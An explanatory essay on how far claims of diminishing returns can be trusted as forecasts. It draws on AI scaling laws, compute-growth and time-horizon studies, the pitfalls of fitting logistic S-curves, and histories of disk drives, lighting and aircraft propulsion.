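# Whether claims of diminishing returns in AI progress are reliable forecasts

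## What a claim of diminishing returns says and how it can be checked

In economics, diminishing returns means that each further unit of an input yields less improvement than the one before. A second gardener on a small plot, for example, adds less to the harvest than the first did. The input can be labour, money, computing power, data or research effort. Writers on technology often argue that because gains in some machine or method require more input than they used to, progress must be about to slow, or is nearly over. Engineers and commentators have made such forecasts about aircraft engines and computer chips, and since 2022 about artificial intelligence (AI).

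People use "diminishing returns" to mean three different things. In the strict sense, it means that each additional unit of input yields a smaller gain. It can also mean a slowdown, where a stated measure improves less each year, or a ceiling, a level that performance cannot pass however much anyone spends.

Diminishing returns, slowing progress and a nearby ceiling are easily confused, but inferring one from another is usually a mistake. AI systems can keep improving even if each added unit of input, such as compute, yields less than the last, as long as developers keep adding more. A ceiling may be close even if progress hasn't slowed yet. Progress can also slow because developers cut their budgets, even if the return on each unit of input stays the same.

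### Four ways to argue for a slowdown

In a maturity argument, forecasters infer from slowing progress that a limit is near. For example, a beginning typist goes from 20 words a minute to 50 in her first year and to 55 in her second, and her teacher concludes from this slowdown alone that she is near her best. Forecasters who argue this way often draw an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. They assume that no second climb will follow, but a course in touch-typing might start one for the typist.

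A limit argument starts from a physical or engineering bound close to present performance. An electric kettle already puts most of its electricity into the water as heat, so no future kettle will boil a litre with a quarter of the electricity. The physics is solid, but it limits only the electricity needed per litre, and people can still make tea more cheaply by boiling less water.

In an exhaustion argument, the forecaster divides the supply of a resource by the rate at which it is used to estimate when it will run out. A driver with 40 litres of petrol in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres will stop after 500 kilometres, unless she refuels or leaves the car and takes the train. Taking the train would be a substitution, which means replacing a component, input or method with another that serves the same purpose.

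The rising-effort argument is that the same amount of progress takes more and more work. For example, if a proofreader finds forty misprints in the first hour and ten in the second, the publisher must keep adding proofreaders to find forty an hour. Rising effort implies a slowdown only if we also assume that the publisher will run out of proofreaders or patience.

### Scaling laws, and an example in numbers

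The difference between returns and speed is unusually easy to see in AI because researchers have measured the returns and expressed them in a formula. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Its loss is a measure of the error in its predictions, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a power of the compute, the amount of training data or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model).

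Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along such power curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, with a well-chosen model size at each budget, the exponent was about −0.05:

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Starting from a loss of 100 and one unit of compute, the loss falls to 89 and then to 79. The first step takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90, so the gain per unit falls more than tenfold. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, about a factor of a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) treats accuracy as the inverse of loss, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy.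 Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew that fast.

So returns diminish severely from the first unit of compute to the last, but the loss still falls by the same percentage each year if compute keeps growing by the same factor. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of four to six. Fivefold growth multiplies the loss by 5^(−0.05), or about 0.92, each year, so the loss falls by about 8% a year for as long as that growth lasts.

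What would change it is the growth of the input. Growth compounds, so halving the rate means going from a factor of 5 a year to its square root, about 2.2 (two years at 2.2 make one year at 5). The same formula then gives:

| Path of compute | Fall in loss, first year | Fall in loss, tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold every year | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Grows at half that rate, 2.2-fold every year | 3.9% | 3.9% |
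| Grows by the same fixed amount every year, doubling in the first | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Stays constant | 0% | 0% |

The exponent is the same in every row, so whether progress slows depends on what people do with the money, the chips and the power stations. The halved row is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's stock has roughly tripled, and that a developer cannot keep growing faster than the total indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading companies' growth will slow, or they will dominate the industry, or both, and it sees no reason to call the result a "wall".

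Whether progress appears to slow can depend on how the yearly rate is measured. If the loss starts at 100 and falls by about 8 per cent a year, it drops 7.7 points in the first year but only 3.7 in the tenth. This is a slowdown in points but not in percentages. Both descriptions are correct, so a definition of a slowdown needs to state which measure it uses.

Better methods act like extra compute. Forethought cites estimates that improved algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined with fourfold growth in actual compute, this makes effective compute grow twelvefold and loss fall by nearly 12% each year, even though the exponent is no better than before. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) includes time in the formula. If developers spend the same physical resources every year, then with Lu's exponent of 0.063,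 ten years without any gain in efficiency would remove about 14% of the loss that training can remove, compared with about 25% if efficiency doubled every two years.

That qualification, "can remove at all", brings in the ceiling (for loss, a floor). Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor, though they noted that performance would have to flatten somewhere before zero loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted one that has a floor, with N for parameters and D for the fragments of text, or tokens, in the training data:

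loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above that minimum. The constant sets the limit on improvement, while the exponents determine how quickly returns diminish, and either could change without affecting the other.

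There is some reason to doubt the fitted exponents. When a compute budget is split in the best way, the two exponents combine to give about 0.15 for the part of the loss above the floor, three times the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for the whole loss. Some of that gap may arise because Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that doing so can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature in their results, which a pure power law does not have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

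Still, if the law holds even roughly, the claim that AI shows diminishing returns has been true since 2020 and is not new. A short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, proposes reserving the phrase for results worse than the known power law predicts. That would be a much stronger claim, and measurements could refute it.

### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

People use language models to answer questions or write software, and performance on such tasks does not always improve steadily as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated noisily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The same task could also behave differently in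 two laboratories' setups. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss corresponds to capability across changes of scale and design when the training data stays the same. Loss is probably a decent guide to capability within one training recipe, but a poor guide to performance on any single task.

A small gain on one measure can also be a large gain on another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task with many steps, in which any mistake makes the whole task fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it finishes half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, but each gain doubles the task length. The same models would therefore show diminishing returns on a chart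 of accuracy and steady exponential growth on a chart of task length.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models without those assumptions by having them keep a running sum, with the numbers and instructions supplied. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but larger ones kept the sum correct for many more turns. Accuracy also fell as a model's own earlier errors accumulated in its context. The formula therefore overestimates how well ordinary models do on long tasks, although earlier errors did not reduce accuracy in this way for models that reason at length before answering.

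A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon's growth rate as proportional to that of compute. Halving compute growth would therefore lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from the seven months seen over 2019–2025 to fourteen. Under OpenAI's projection of its spending, systems that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The result depends on the contestable assumption that compute for experiments is the bottleneck for better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up the research by their own labour. The supporting test used only two families of models, and the paper does not call it decisive.

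### Five questions for scoring a claim

The same questions apply to a forecast about jet engines and a forecast about language models:

1. Which measure did the forecaster expect to stop improving, or to improve more slowly?
2. Which inputs did the forecaster assume, and how fast would they grow?
3. By what date would this happen?
4. What happened to that measure?
5. What happened to the purpose that the measure served?

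A reader can look for the answers to the first three questions on the day the forecast appears. The last two can only be answered later, and their answers may differ. For example, the limit on kettles may hold exactly while tea still gets cheaper.

Many claims fall at the first question. A blog post on Econlib, an economics site, argued in November 2024 that language models faced severe diminishing returns to more data. Its comparison is a good one: someone who has absorbed 10 well-chosen economics textbooks and then reads 100 more will not know ten times as much economics, and perhaps not twice as much. But the forecast it drew was that progress towards "super general intelligence" may come "more slowly than some of its proponents expect". How slowly, on what measure, and which proponents? Almost any future fits. (The post is candid about its author's limited knowledge of AI, and allows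 that other methods might get round the shortage of data.)

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to score past forecasts of ten years or more and found many too imprecise to judge. Few gave a degree of confidence, and most had no baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined forecasts from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book's forecast of direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers is easy to check, but its forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which Open Philanthropy gives as an example of ambiguous phrasing, was almost certain to come true.

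*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes a precise claim about how accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, changes with training compute. Shukla fits an S-curve anchored to two models and concludes that accuracy will level off near 95%, with each further tenfold increase in compute eventually adding less than one percentage point. A reader can check both this prediction and the calculation behind it. Shukla takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their formula it is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, well outside the range of 0.26 to 0.42 that Shukla allows for error.

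Even here the score is incomplete, because Shukla gives no date. The measure has so far behaved much as the curve suggests. An unofficial tracker, AnotherWrapper, put the best score at 92.4% in October 2026, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro* page lists the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show much further improvement. But scores on any test capped at 100% eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving. The test was meant to track general ability, and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, Epoch AI's trends page shows the best models gaining 14 points a year since September 2024. That figure does not measure returns to compute, so it does not refute Shukla's narrow claim, but it does count against Shukla's advice to businesses that the next generation of models would be only marginally better.

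## Reading a coming plateau from the shape of a curve

Shukla's forecast for MMLU-Pro relied on the most exact form of the maturity argument, which forecasters also apply to many things besides language models. They choose a measure of performance, collect its past values and fit an S-curve to them. They then extend the curve to estimate a ceiling and the date by which progress will have nearly stopped.

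The usual choice of S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y(t) is the measure at time t, L is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches, and k is the growth rate. While y is small compared with L, it grows by a factor of about exp(k) per unit of time, so k = 0.5 means growth of roughly 65% a year if t is in years. The midpoint, or inflection point, is t0, when y equals half of L. Yearly gains increase until t0 and shrink afterwards.

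The ceiling of a logistic curve is always twice its value at the midpoint, where growth begins to slow. Anyone who fits such a curve and concludes that growth has just begun to slow is therefore also predicting that performance will at most double from its current level, and a bend in the curve is weak evidence for so strong a prediction.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the same curve as an equation for growth:

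growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

The k × y part is growth that feeds on itself, as when each buyer of a new gadget shows it to friends. The bracket slows this growth. At 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so the slowing is almost undetectable. At 90%, it equals 0.1. Early measurements therefore provide plenty of evidence about k and very little about L, and the reverse is true of measurements past the midpoint.

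### Why early measurements do not fix the ceiling

Suppose two technologies both start at 1 with k = 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 |

At time 4 the two readings are about 6% apart, and ordinary measurement error would hide that gap. By time 10 the gap is obvious, but the technology with the lower ceiling passed its midpoint at 9.2, so the forecaster learns about the slowdown after it has begun.

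This assumes that the forecaster knows k. In practice, k has to be estimated from the same few points, which makes forecasting even harder. If the second technology has k = 0.486 instead of 0.5, the two curves stay within about 1.3% of each other through time 4, yet they level off at 100 and 1,000.

Estimating the ceiling can be even harder than this, because logistic growth assumes that the percentage growth rate falls gradually from the very start, and real technologies may not slow down that way. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of growth that is purely exponential until it reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to slow. Below that point, even unlimited, exact measurements contain no information about the ceiling. Something like this could easily happen with a new product if enthusiasts buy it first and everyone else behaves differently.

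A logistic curve fitted during the rise tends to predict a plateau too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve at successive dates as the cases came in. Until the true inflection, at around time 20, the estimated inflection kept landing near the date of the forecast, so at almost any point in the rise the fit would have shown growth about to slow. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns of a related bias in which fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. It recommends making several fits and favouring the one with the highest ceiling.

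In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) made some 35,000 fits to simulated data and tabulated the uncertainty in the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives an example from these tables. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the fitted ceiling is accurate to within 20%, with 95% confidence.

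Estimates of a curve's ceiling are much more precise when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the cumulative output of traditional oil extraction in the United States. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the estimated uncertainty in the ceiling is only 2.8%. By contrast, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a mathematical study, found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when it used only early and middle data.

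An error of 20% is respectable, but a forecaster can't easily claim it. Knowing that the data cover half of the curve requires knowing the ceiling, which the fit was supposed to estimate. The tables also account only for noise around a logistic curve. The technology may be following some other path, and a close fit does little to rule that out. In 1998, Meade and Islam, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, simulated data from known processes and found that goodness of fit alone was an inadequate guide to which model had produced the data.

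### Where the logistic curve earns its keep

The logistic curve still describes many completed histories very well, and in some of them there is a good reason for the fit. Modis, who by 2007 had been fitting two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, requires that the thing being measured multiply and compete for a limited resource. Sales of a new product can meet both conditions, because buyers attract other buyers and the market eventually fills up.

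Machine performance is a more doubtful case for logistic growth, because an engine's efficiency doesn't multiply and it is unclear what limited resource a chip's speed would compete for. Modis does allow a forecaster to infer logistic growth from a good fit over a large section of the curve, but by then most of the history has already happened.

Oil forecasts show how much a prediction's accuracy depends on what is measured. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, which it did. He also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues chart many later predictions of an imminent peak, made while world production kept rising. The US fit in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* is excellent partly because it counts only oil from traditional extraction. Newer methods eventually took total US output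 past its old peak, so a forecast that was correct for traditional extraction would have been a poor guide to the total oil supply.

Forecasts of a plateau can be badly wrong even for epidemics, which look like an ideal case because infections multiply in a finite population. Sandberg and colleagues report that logistic fits worked well in retrospect on outbreaks in China. But a peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 would peak that October, with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, the real count was at least ten times that.

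The most common objection is that some new invention might upset the forecast. Modis answers that if competitors launched powerful new products throughout the period the data cover, the curve already reflects such launches, and more of them will not disturb it. This is a good point about ordinary innovation, but it doesn't cover an event unlike anything in the record, such as the first use of an entirely new method.

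Modis reports that his own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, even though he had corrected for the low-ceiling bias. He calls this bad luck and fairly points out that it lies within the expected error.

Modis's view of Microsoft turned out much worse. He fitted logistic curves to the company's inflation-adjusted revenue in two ways. A curve fitted to revenue levels off, while one fitted to cumulative revenue implies that revenue rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Modis thought that Microsoft's niche could well be half full, and he favoured the version with the decline. Microsoft reported revenue of about $51 billion in fiscal 2007 and about $282 billion in fiscal 2025. Modis had made an exception for a change so great that Microsoft became in effect "a different species", and a defender could say that cloud computing was such a change.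 But if the forecaster can decide afterwards whether such a change happened, it is hard to see what result would count against him.

### A recent fit to AI progress

The same procedure has produced a forecast of an early plateau for AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons that the research organisation METR had measured for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, less than six months before the release of the newest model in the data. Sandberg and colleagues' simulation gives reason to be suspicious of a date so close to the present.

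Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data very well, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. However, METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a given percentage error counted equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the early models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, hardly affect their curve, which depends mostly on the models of 2024 and 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two error figures are not directly comparable.

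Later measurements are well above the curve. GPT-5 appeared two months after the supposed inflection, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put its horizon at 214 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, so even a generous estimate, using GPT-5's horizon as the midpoint, puts the ceiling at about seven hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

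Calling this a failed prediction would be unfair. Ge and colleagues say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they want to show how fragile existing forecasts are. Still, what happened to their curve shows that its small error was not evidence of a nearby ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason at length before answering. The first has its inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, a full year after the inflection of the single curve, though both fits use measurements of the same AI systems. They prove that when several such curves are multiplied together, with their midpoints spaced out in time, their product grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling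 rate, until the last midpoint has passed, and then levels off. A series of S-curves can therefore look like steady growth as long as new ones keep starting, and fitting the old curves can't show whether another will start.

### Tests on the history of technology

Managers adopted the S-curve largely because of Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant. A chapter of his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* presents it as a new forecasting tool, and the MIT course syllabus *The Evolution of Markets and Patterns of Technology* assigned that chapter as reading. Foster argued that established firms keep investing effort in a technology near its limit while newcomers start on the next one. A manager who watches for the curve to flatten can switch in time. The syllabus also includes a good question for students: how would you determine what to map on the vertical axis?

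Foster's version of the curve plots performance against effort, whereas most forecasts plot it against time. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a case where this works well. Chemical companies used to make phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of plastics, from naphthalene. Between 1940 and 1958, their scientists spent about 100 person-years improving the process, and performance rose steadily. From 1958 to 1972, they spent another 70 and achieved little, and eventually progress stopped.

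That comes to between five and six person-years a year in the first period and five in the second. The companies were therefore still trying, but the returns to their effort had collapsed. A manager who called naphthalene mature in the early 1960s would have been right, partly because advances in oil refining made orthoxylene, a rival raw material that had cost 20% more, plentiful at about the same time. No one could have predicted that from a chart of naphthalene's performance.

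Clayton Christensen tested the idea on disk drives in two 1992 papers in *Production and Operations Management*. The first, on components, partly supports Foster, since individual components did improve along S-curves. But the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some manufacturers got far more performance out of an established component than others had before abandoning it. A manager who assumed a component had reached its limit because the firm's own curve had flattened could therefore be badly wrong, and a competitor might already be getting more out of the same component.

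Firms that switched early to new components also gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones, and newcomers were worse than incumbents at component innovation. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve, Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers did have an advantage in architectural innovation, which means putting components together in new ways. These results come from one unusually fast-moving industry, so they may not apply everywhere.

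Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined the performance of 23 technologies in a 2004 working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, and of 14 technologies in four markets in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Marketing*. They found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped sharply, rather than following the single S-curve that the theory predicted.

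Lighting is an example. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years, and arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years, overtook them. After almost 20 years, according to a summary by Sood and Tellis, a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in front. A logistic curve fitted near the end of that flat period could have matched the data very well. The data would have seemed to cover nearly the whole curve, and the calculated uncertainty in the ceiling would have been small, but the forecast would have been wrong. The rule that fits improve after the inflection therefore holds only if the inflection belongs to the technology's whole history and not to one step of it.

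*Demystifying Disruption*, a later study by the same pair in *Marketing Science*, extends the data to 36 technologies in seven markets. It again finds that rival technologies overtake each other more than once, and that several can coexist. Managers who drop a technology because a rival has passed it may therefore be dropping one that will lead again within a decade.

Foster's supporters can reply that Sood and Tellis tracked performance over calendar time, and a technology can stand still for years because nobody is working on it. If performance were plotted against effort, some of the steps might shrink or even merge into a smooth curve. That could well be true, but a forecaster would then need to know how much effort people are going to make.

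### Flat stretches, ceilings and forecasts that come true because people believe them

A flat stretch on a chart shows that a measure did not improve for some period. A ceiling would mean that no one could improve it further, including people who have not tried yet. The chart looks the same whether or not there is a ceiling, so determining whether one exists requires other evidence.

Physics sometimes sets the ceiling. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of sailing ships, whose speed depends on the power of the wind. Applying such a limit to a real technology takes care, since people have a long history of declaring limits for optical lithography in chip-making too early. Sometimes only the measure has a ceiling, as with MMLU-Pro, where scores cannot exceed 100%. The record of effort also helps, because fourteen years of steady work on naphthalene with little progress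 are much better evidence of a limit than fourteen years in which everyone was working on something else.

Effort also matters because forecasts change it. Suppose 100 engineers improve a component by 10% a year. After a slightly disappointing year, their manager decides that the component is mature and moves 80 of them to its successor. The remaining 20 improve it by 3% a year. The chart now flattens as the manager predicted, and anyone who fits a curve to it will find a ceiling just above the current level.

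Christensen concluded that forecasts of maturity may have caused the lack of progress in some established disk-drive components, rather than resulting from it. His evidence was that some manufacturers gave up on a component while others kept working on it and got far more performance from it, so the first group's flat curve cannot have marked a physical limit.

Moving the engineers may still have been a sensible decision. A successor can be the better investment even if the old component has years of improvement left, and a firm cannot pursue everything. But a manager who makes that choice does not learn where the old component's limit lies. Outsiders can find out only if a competitor kept working on it. When a whole industry acts on the same forecast, no such competitor exists, and people accept the forecast as correct without a test.

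## Aircraft propulsion: which claims of maturity held

Aircraft engines are a better test of such forecasts, because rivals in other firms and countries often kept working on what experts had dismissed. Some of those experts were badly wrong, but others pointed to limits that have held for sixty years or more.

### The propeller's speed limit

A propeller blade is a small wing, and like any wing it works badly when air meets it at close to the speed of sound. Drag rises sharply and lift falls. The blade tips reach that speed well before the aircraft does, because they go round while also moving forward. The two motions are at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras's theorem:

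tip speed = √(flight speed² + rotation speed²)

Suppose a propeller's tips go round at 700 miles an hour. At a flight speed of 300, they meet the air at about 760, which is roughly the speed of sound at sea level. At a flight speed of 500, they meet it at 860. To get back to 760, a designer would have to slow the tips to about 570, and slower blades of the same size give less thrust.

Anyone who said in 1939 that the piston engine and propeller were close to their top speed was right. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of Hansen's *Engineer in Charge* (1986), describes how the fastest aircraft of that year were already running into these "compressibility effects", which could make an aircraft uncontrollable. In April 1939 a German Messerschmitt set a speed record of 469 miles an hour. In 1989 a heavily modified American fighter raised the record for piston-engined aircraft to 528,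 a gain of 13% in fifty years.

The experts were worse at predicting what would come next. In 1933 Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, published an article titled "Next Decade's Aero Engines Will Be Advanced But Not Radical". He expected any radically different engine to appear in cars before it appeared in aircraft. Dawson (1991), in *Engines and Innovation*, a history of a NASA engine laboratory, says this expectation was wrong. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer and test pilot, was able to look for an engine suited to flight because he did not come from the car-engine tradition. Fedden's forecast for the decade was still roughly right, since nearly every military aircraft in service in 1943 had piston engines.

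In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant argued that engineers sometimes abandon a technology that still works well because scientific theory implies that it will fail under future conditions. He called such a predicted failure a presumptive anomaly, and based the idea on the propeller. Propellers worked well in the early 1930s, but aerodynamic theory implied both that they would fail near the speed of sound and that a streamlined aircraft could fly that fast. On Constant's account, engineers who understood this went looking for a different engine. A correct claim about a limit therefore sped up progress, because engineers learned from it what they needed to replace.

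Dawson disputes this. The turbojet had two independent inventors, Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, and Dawson finds little evidence that either was thinking about propeller tips. Piston engines had become very complicated, with more cylinders for power, superchargers to force in extra air at altitude, and intercoolers to deal with the heat from the superchargers. Whittle and von Ohain, both outsiders, wanted something simpler. *Exploring Unknown Technology* takes a view closer to Constant's and credits the turbojet largely to aerodynamicists.

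Eastman Jacobs's career gives some support to both sides. Jacobs was a leading aerodynamicist at Langley, the main laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor. In 1935 he attended a conference in Rome where the world's best aerodynamicists discussed flight faster than sound. Von Ohain later said the conference "should have scared the hell out of" the engine manufacturers. Jacobs turned to jet propulsion as aircraft speeds rose, but his design kept the piston engine and used it to drive a fan inside a duct. The military cancelled it in 1943, when turbojets were already flying. Jacobs had reason to look for a replacement because he foresaw the propeller's limit, but he couldn't tell from that limit which replacement would work.

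### The same calculation at twice the speed

In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards compared a jet with a piston engine and propeller. He assumed a top speed of 250 miles an hour, the highest anyone then envisioned, and compressor machinery as heavy as that of industrial turbines. He calculated that the jet would burn four times as much fuel, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, or five times as much, according to Dawson. Buckingham concluded that there was "no prospect whatsoever" that jet propulsion would become practical, even for military use.

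Langley's engineers accepted this for more than a decade. When a naval lieutenant proposed a gas-turbine jet in the late 1920s, Carlton Kemper, a Langley engine specialist, called it impracticable. A colleague listed one thermodynamic impossibility and two practical ones. Jacobs read the same proposal and replied that nobody could judge it without knowing its efficiency, and that some simple tests would help. His superiors sided with the engine specialists. They had a decent reason, since American airlines of the early 1930s were still trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 miles an hour.

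In January 1939 Jacobs had a colleague rework Buckingham's problem for 500 miles an hour, double the original speed. By April 1940 six senior people at Langley, including Kemper, agreed that jets might offer high power with little machinery. None of them knew about the turbojets in Europe, so they changed their minds because of the new calculation rather than foreign success.

Buckingham's calculations were correct, and a propeller is still more efficient than a jet at 250 miles an hour. But he wrongly assumed that aircraft speeds and machinery would stay as they were in 1923.

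### What the committee of June 1940 was asked

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. In a turbojet, the gas then leaves through a nozzle at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward.

A gas turbine's compressor consumes much of the turbine's work. Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, recalled this as the main argument against using one for jet propulsion. The argument was that turbine blades could stand only so much heat, which limited the turbine's work, and that too little would remain after losses to be useful.

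Some invented numbers show how sensitive an engine's net output is to the efficiency of its parts. Suppose a perfect turbine would deliver 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 60. If both are 75% efficient, the turbine delivers 75 and the compressor needs 80, so the engine cannot keep running. At 85% efficiency, the turbine delivers 85 and the compressor needs 71, which leaves 14 units. At 90%, 23 units are left. Hotter gas would also help, because it increases the work a perfect turbine would deliver.

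Whittle complained that people took the poor efficiencies of existing machines for granted. He was convinced he could improve them greatly, and he saw that flight itself would help, because the cold air at high altitude makes the engine more efficient and the aircraft's speed rams air into the compressor.

On 10 June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported to the Secretary of the Navy in *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion*. The Navy had asked about ships, but popular histories often cite the committee's judgement that nobody could build a gas turbine light enough for an aircraft with existing materials. The committee has become a stock example of experts who declared something impossible.

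The committee's answer on ships was encouraging. According to two naval officers writing ten years later (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950, *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*), the Navy asked the Academy to investigate after an enthusiastic 1938 report on Swiss gas turbines. After almost two years, the committee recommended a full naval programme, including a test turbine that could run continuously at 1,500°F. The Navy ordered its first experimental unit, of 3,500 horsepower, that December. Simpson and Sawyer thought events had proved the recommendation wise, though both had a stake in the programme they were defending.

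The judgement on aircraft failed, mainly because of weight. McCutcheon (2023), in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, puts the big industrial gas turbines of the time at about 13 pounds per horsepower and says that they put US Army planners off the idea of using one in an aircraft. A warship could easily carry one, since a destroyer's steam plant weighed 16 pounds per horsepower. At 13 pounds per horsepower, a 2,000-horsepower aircraft engine would weigh 26,000 pounds, about as much as a loaded twin-engined airliner of the day.

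Two months after the committee reported, the aircraft maker Northrop offered the Navy a 2,000-horsepower gas turbine that would weigh about 2,500 pounds without its propeller gearing, or 1.25 pounds per horsepower. This was only a claim on paper. Northrop guaranteed just 1,500 horsepower from an engine under 3,000 pounds, and McCutcheon describes a company attempting more than it was equipped to do. But aircraft gas turbines did achieve roughly that ratio of 1.25. By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer considered 2 pounds per horsepower a conservative figure for gas turbines adapted from aircraft engines.

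The weight could fall so far largely because an aircraft engine doesn't have to last long. Simpson and Sawyer note that a life of 500 hours was acceptable for an aircraft engine but not for a ship's. Designers can make a short-lived engine lighter and run it hotter. The aircraft-type turbines in their 1950 proposal would have taken in gas at 1,900°F, while the committee's test turbine was to run continuously at 1,500°F. A turbojet also saves weight because it needs no propeller or gearbox.

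By June 1940, turbojets had already broken the supposed limit. Whittle had bench-tested an engine in 1937. On 27 August 1939, more than nine months before the committee reported, the Heinkel 178 flew in Germany on a von Ohain turbojet with about 1,100 pounds of thrust. Britain's Gloster E.28/39 followed in May 1941 with a Whittle engine. This work was secret, and even NACA's Langley laboratory heard nothing definite about the British engine until 1943 or the German one until 1944. The committee can hardly be blamed for not knowing about it. But the committee could have analyzed the weight problem without any foreign secrets, as Northrop's engineers did that summer.

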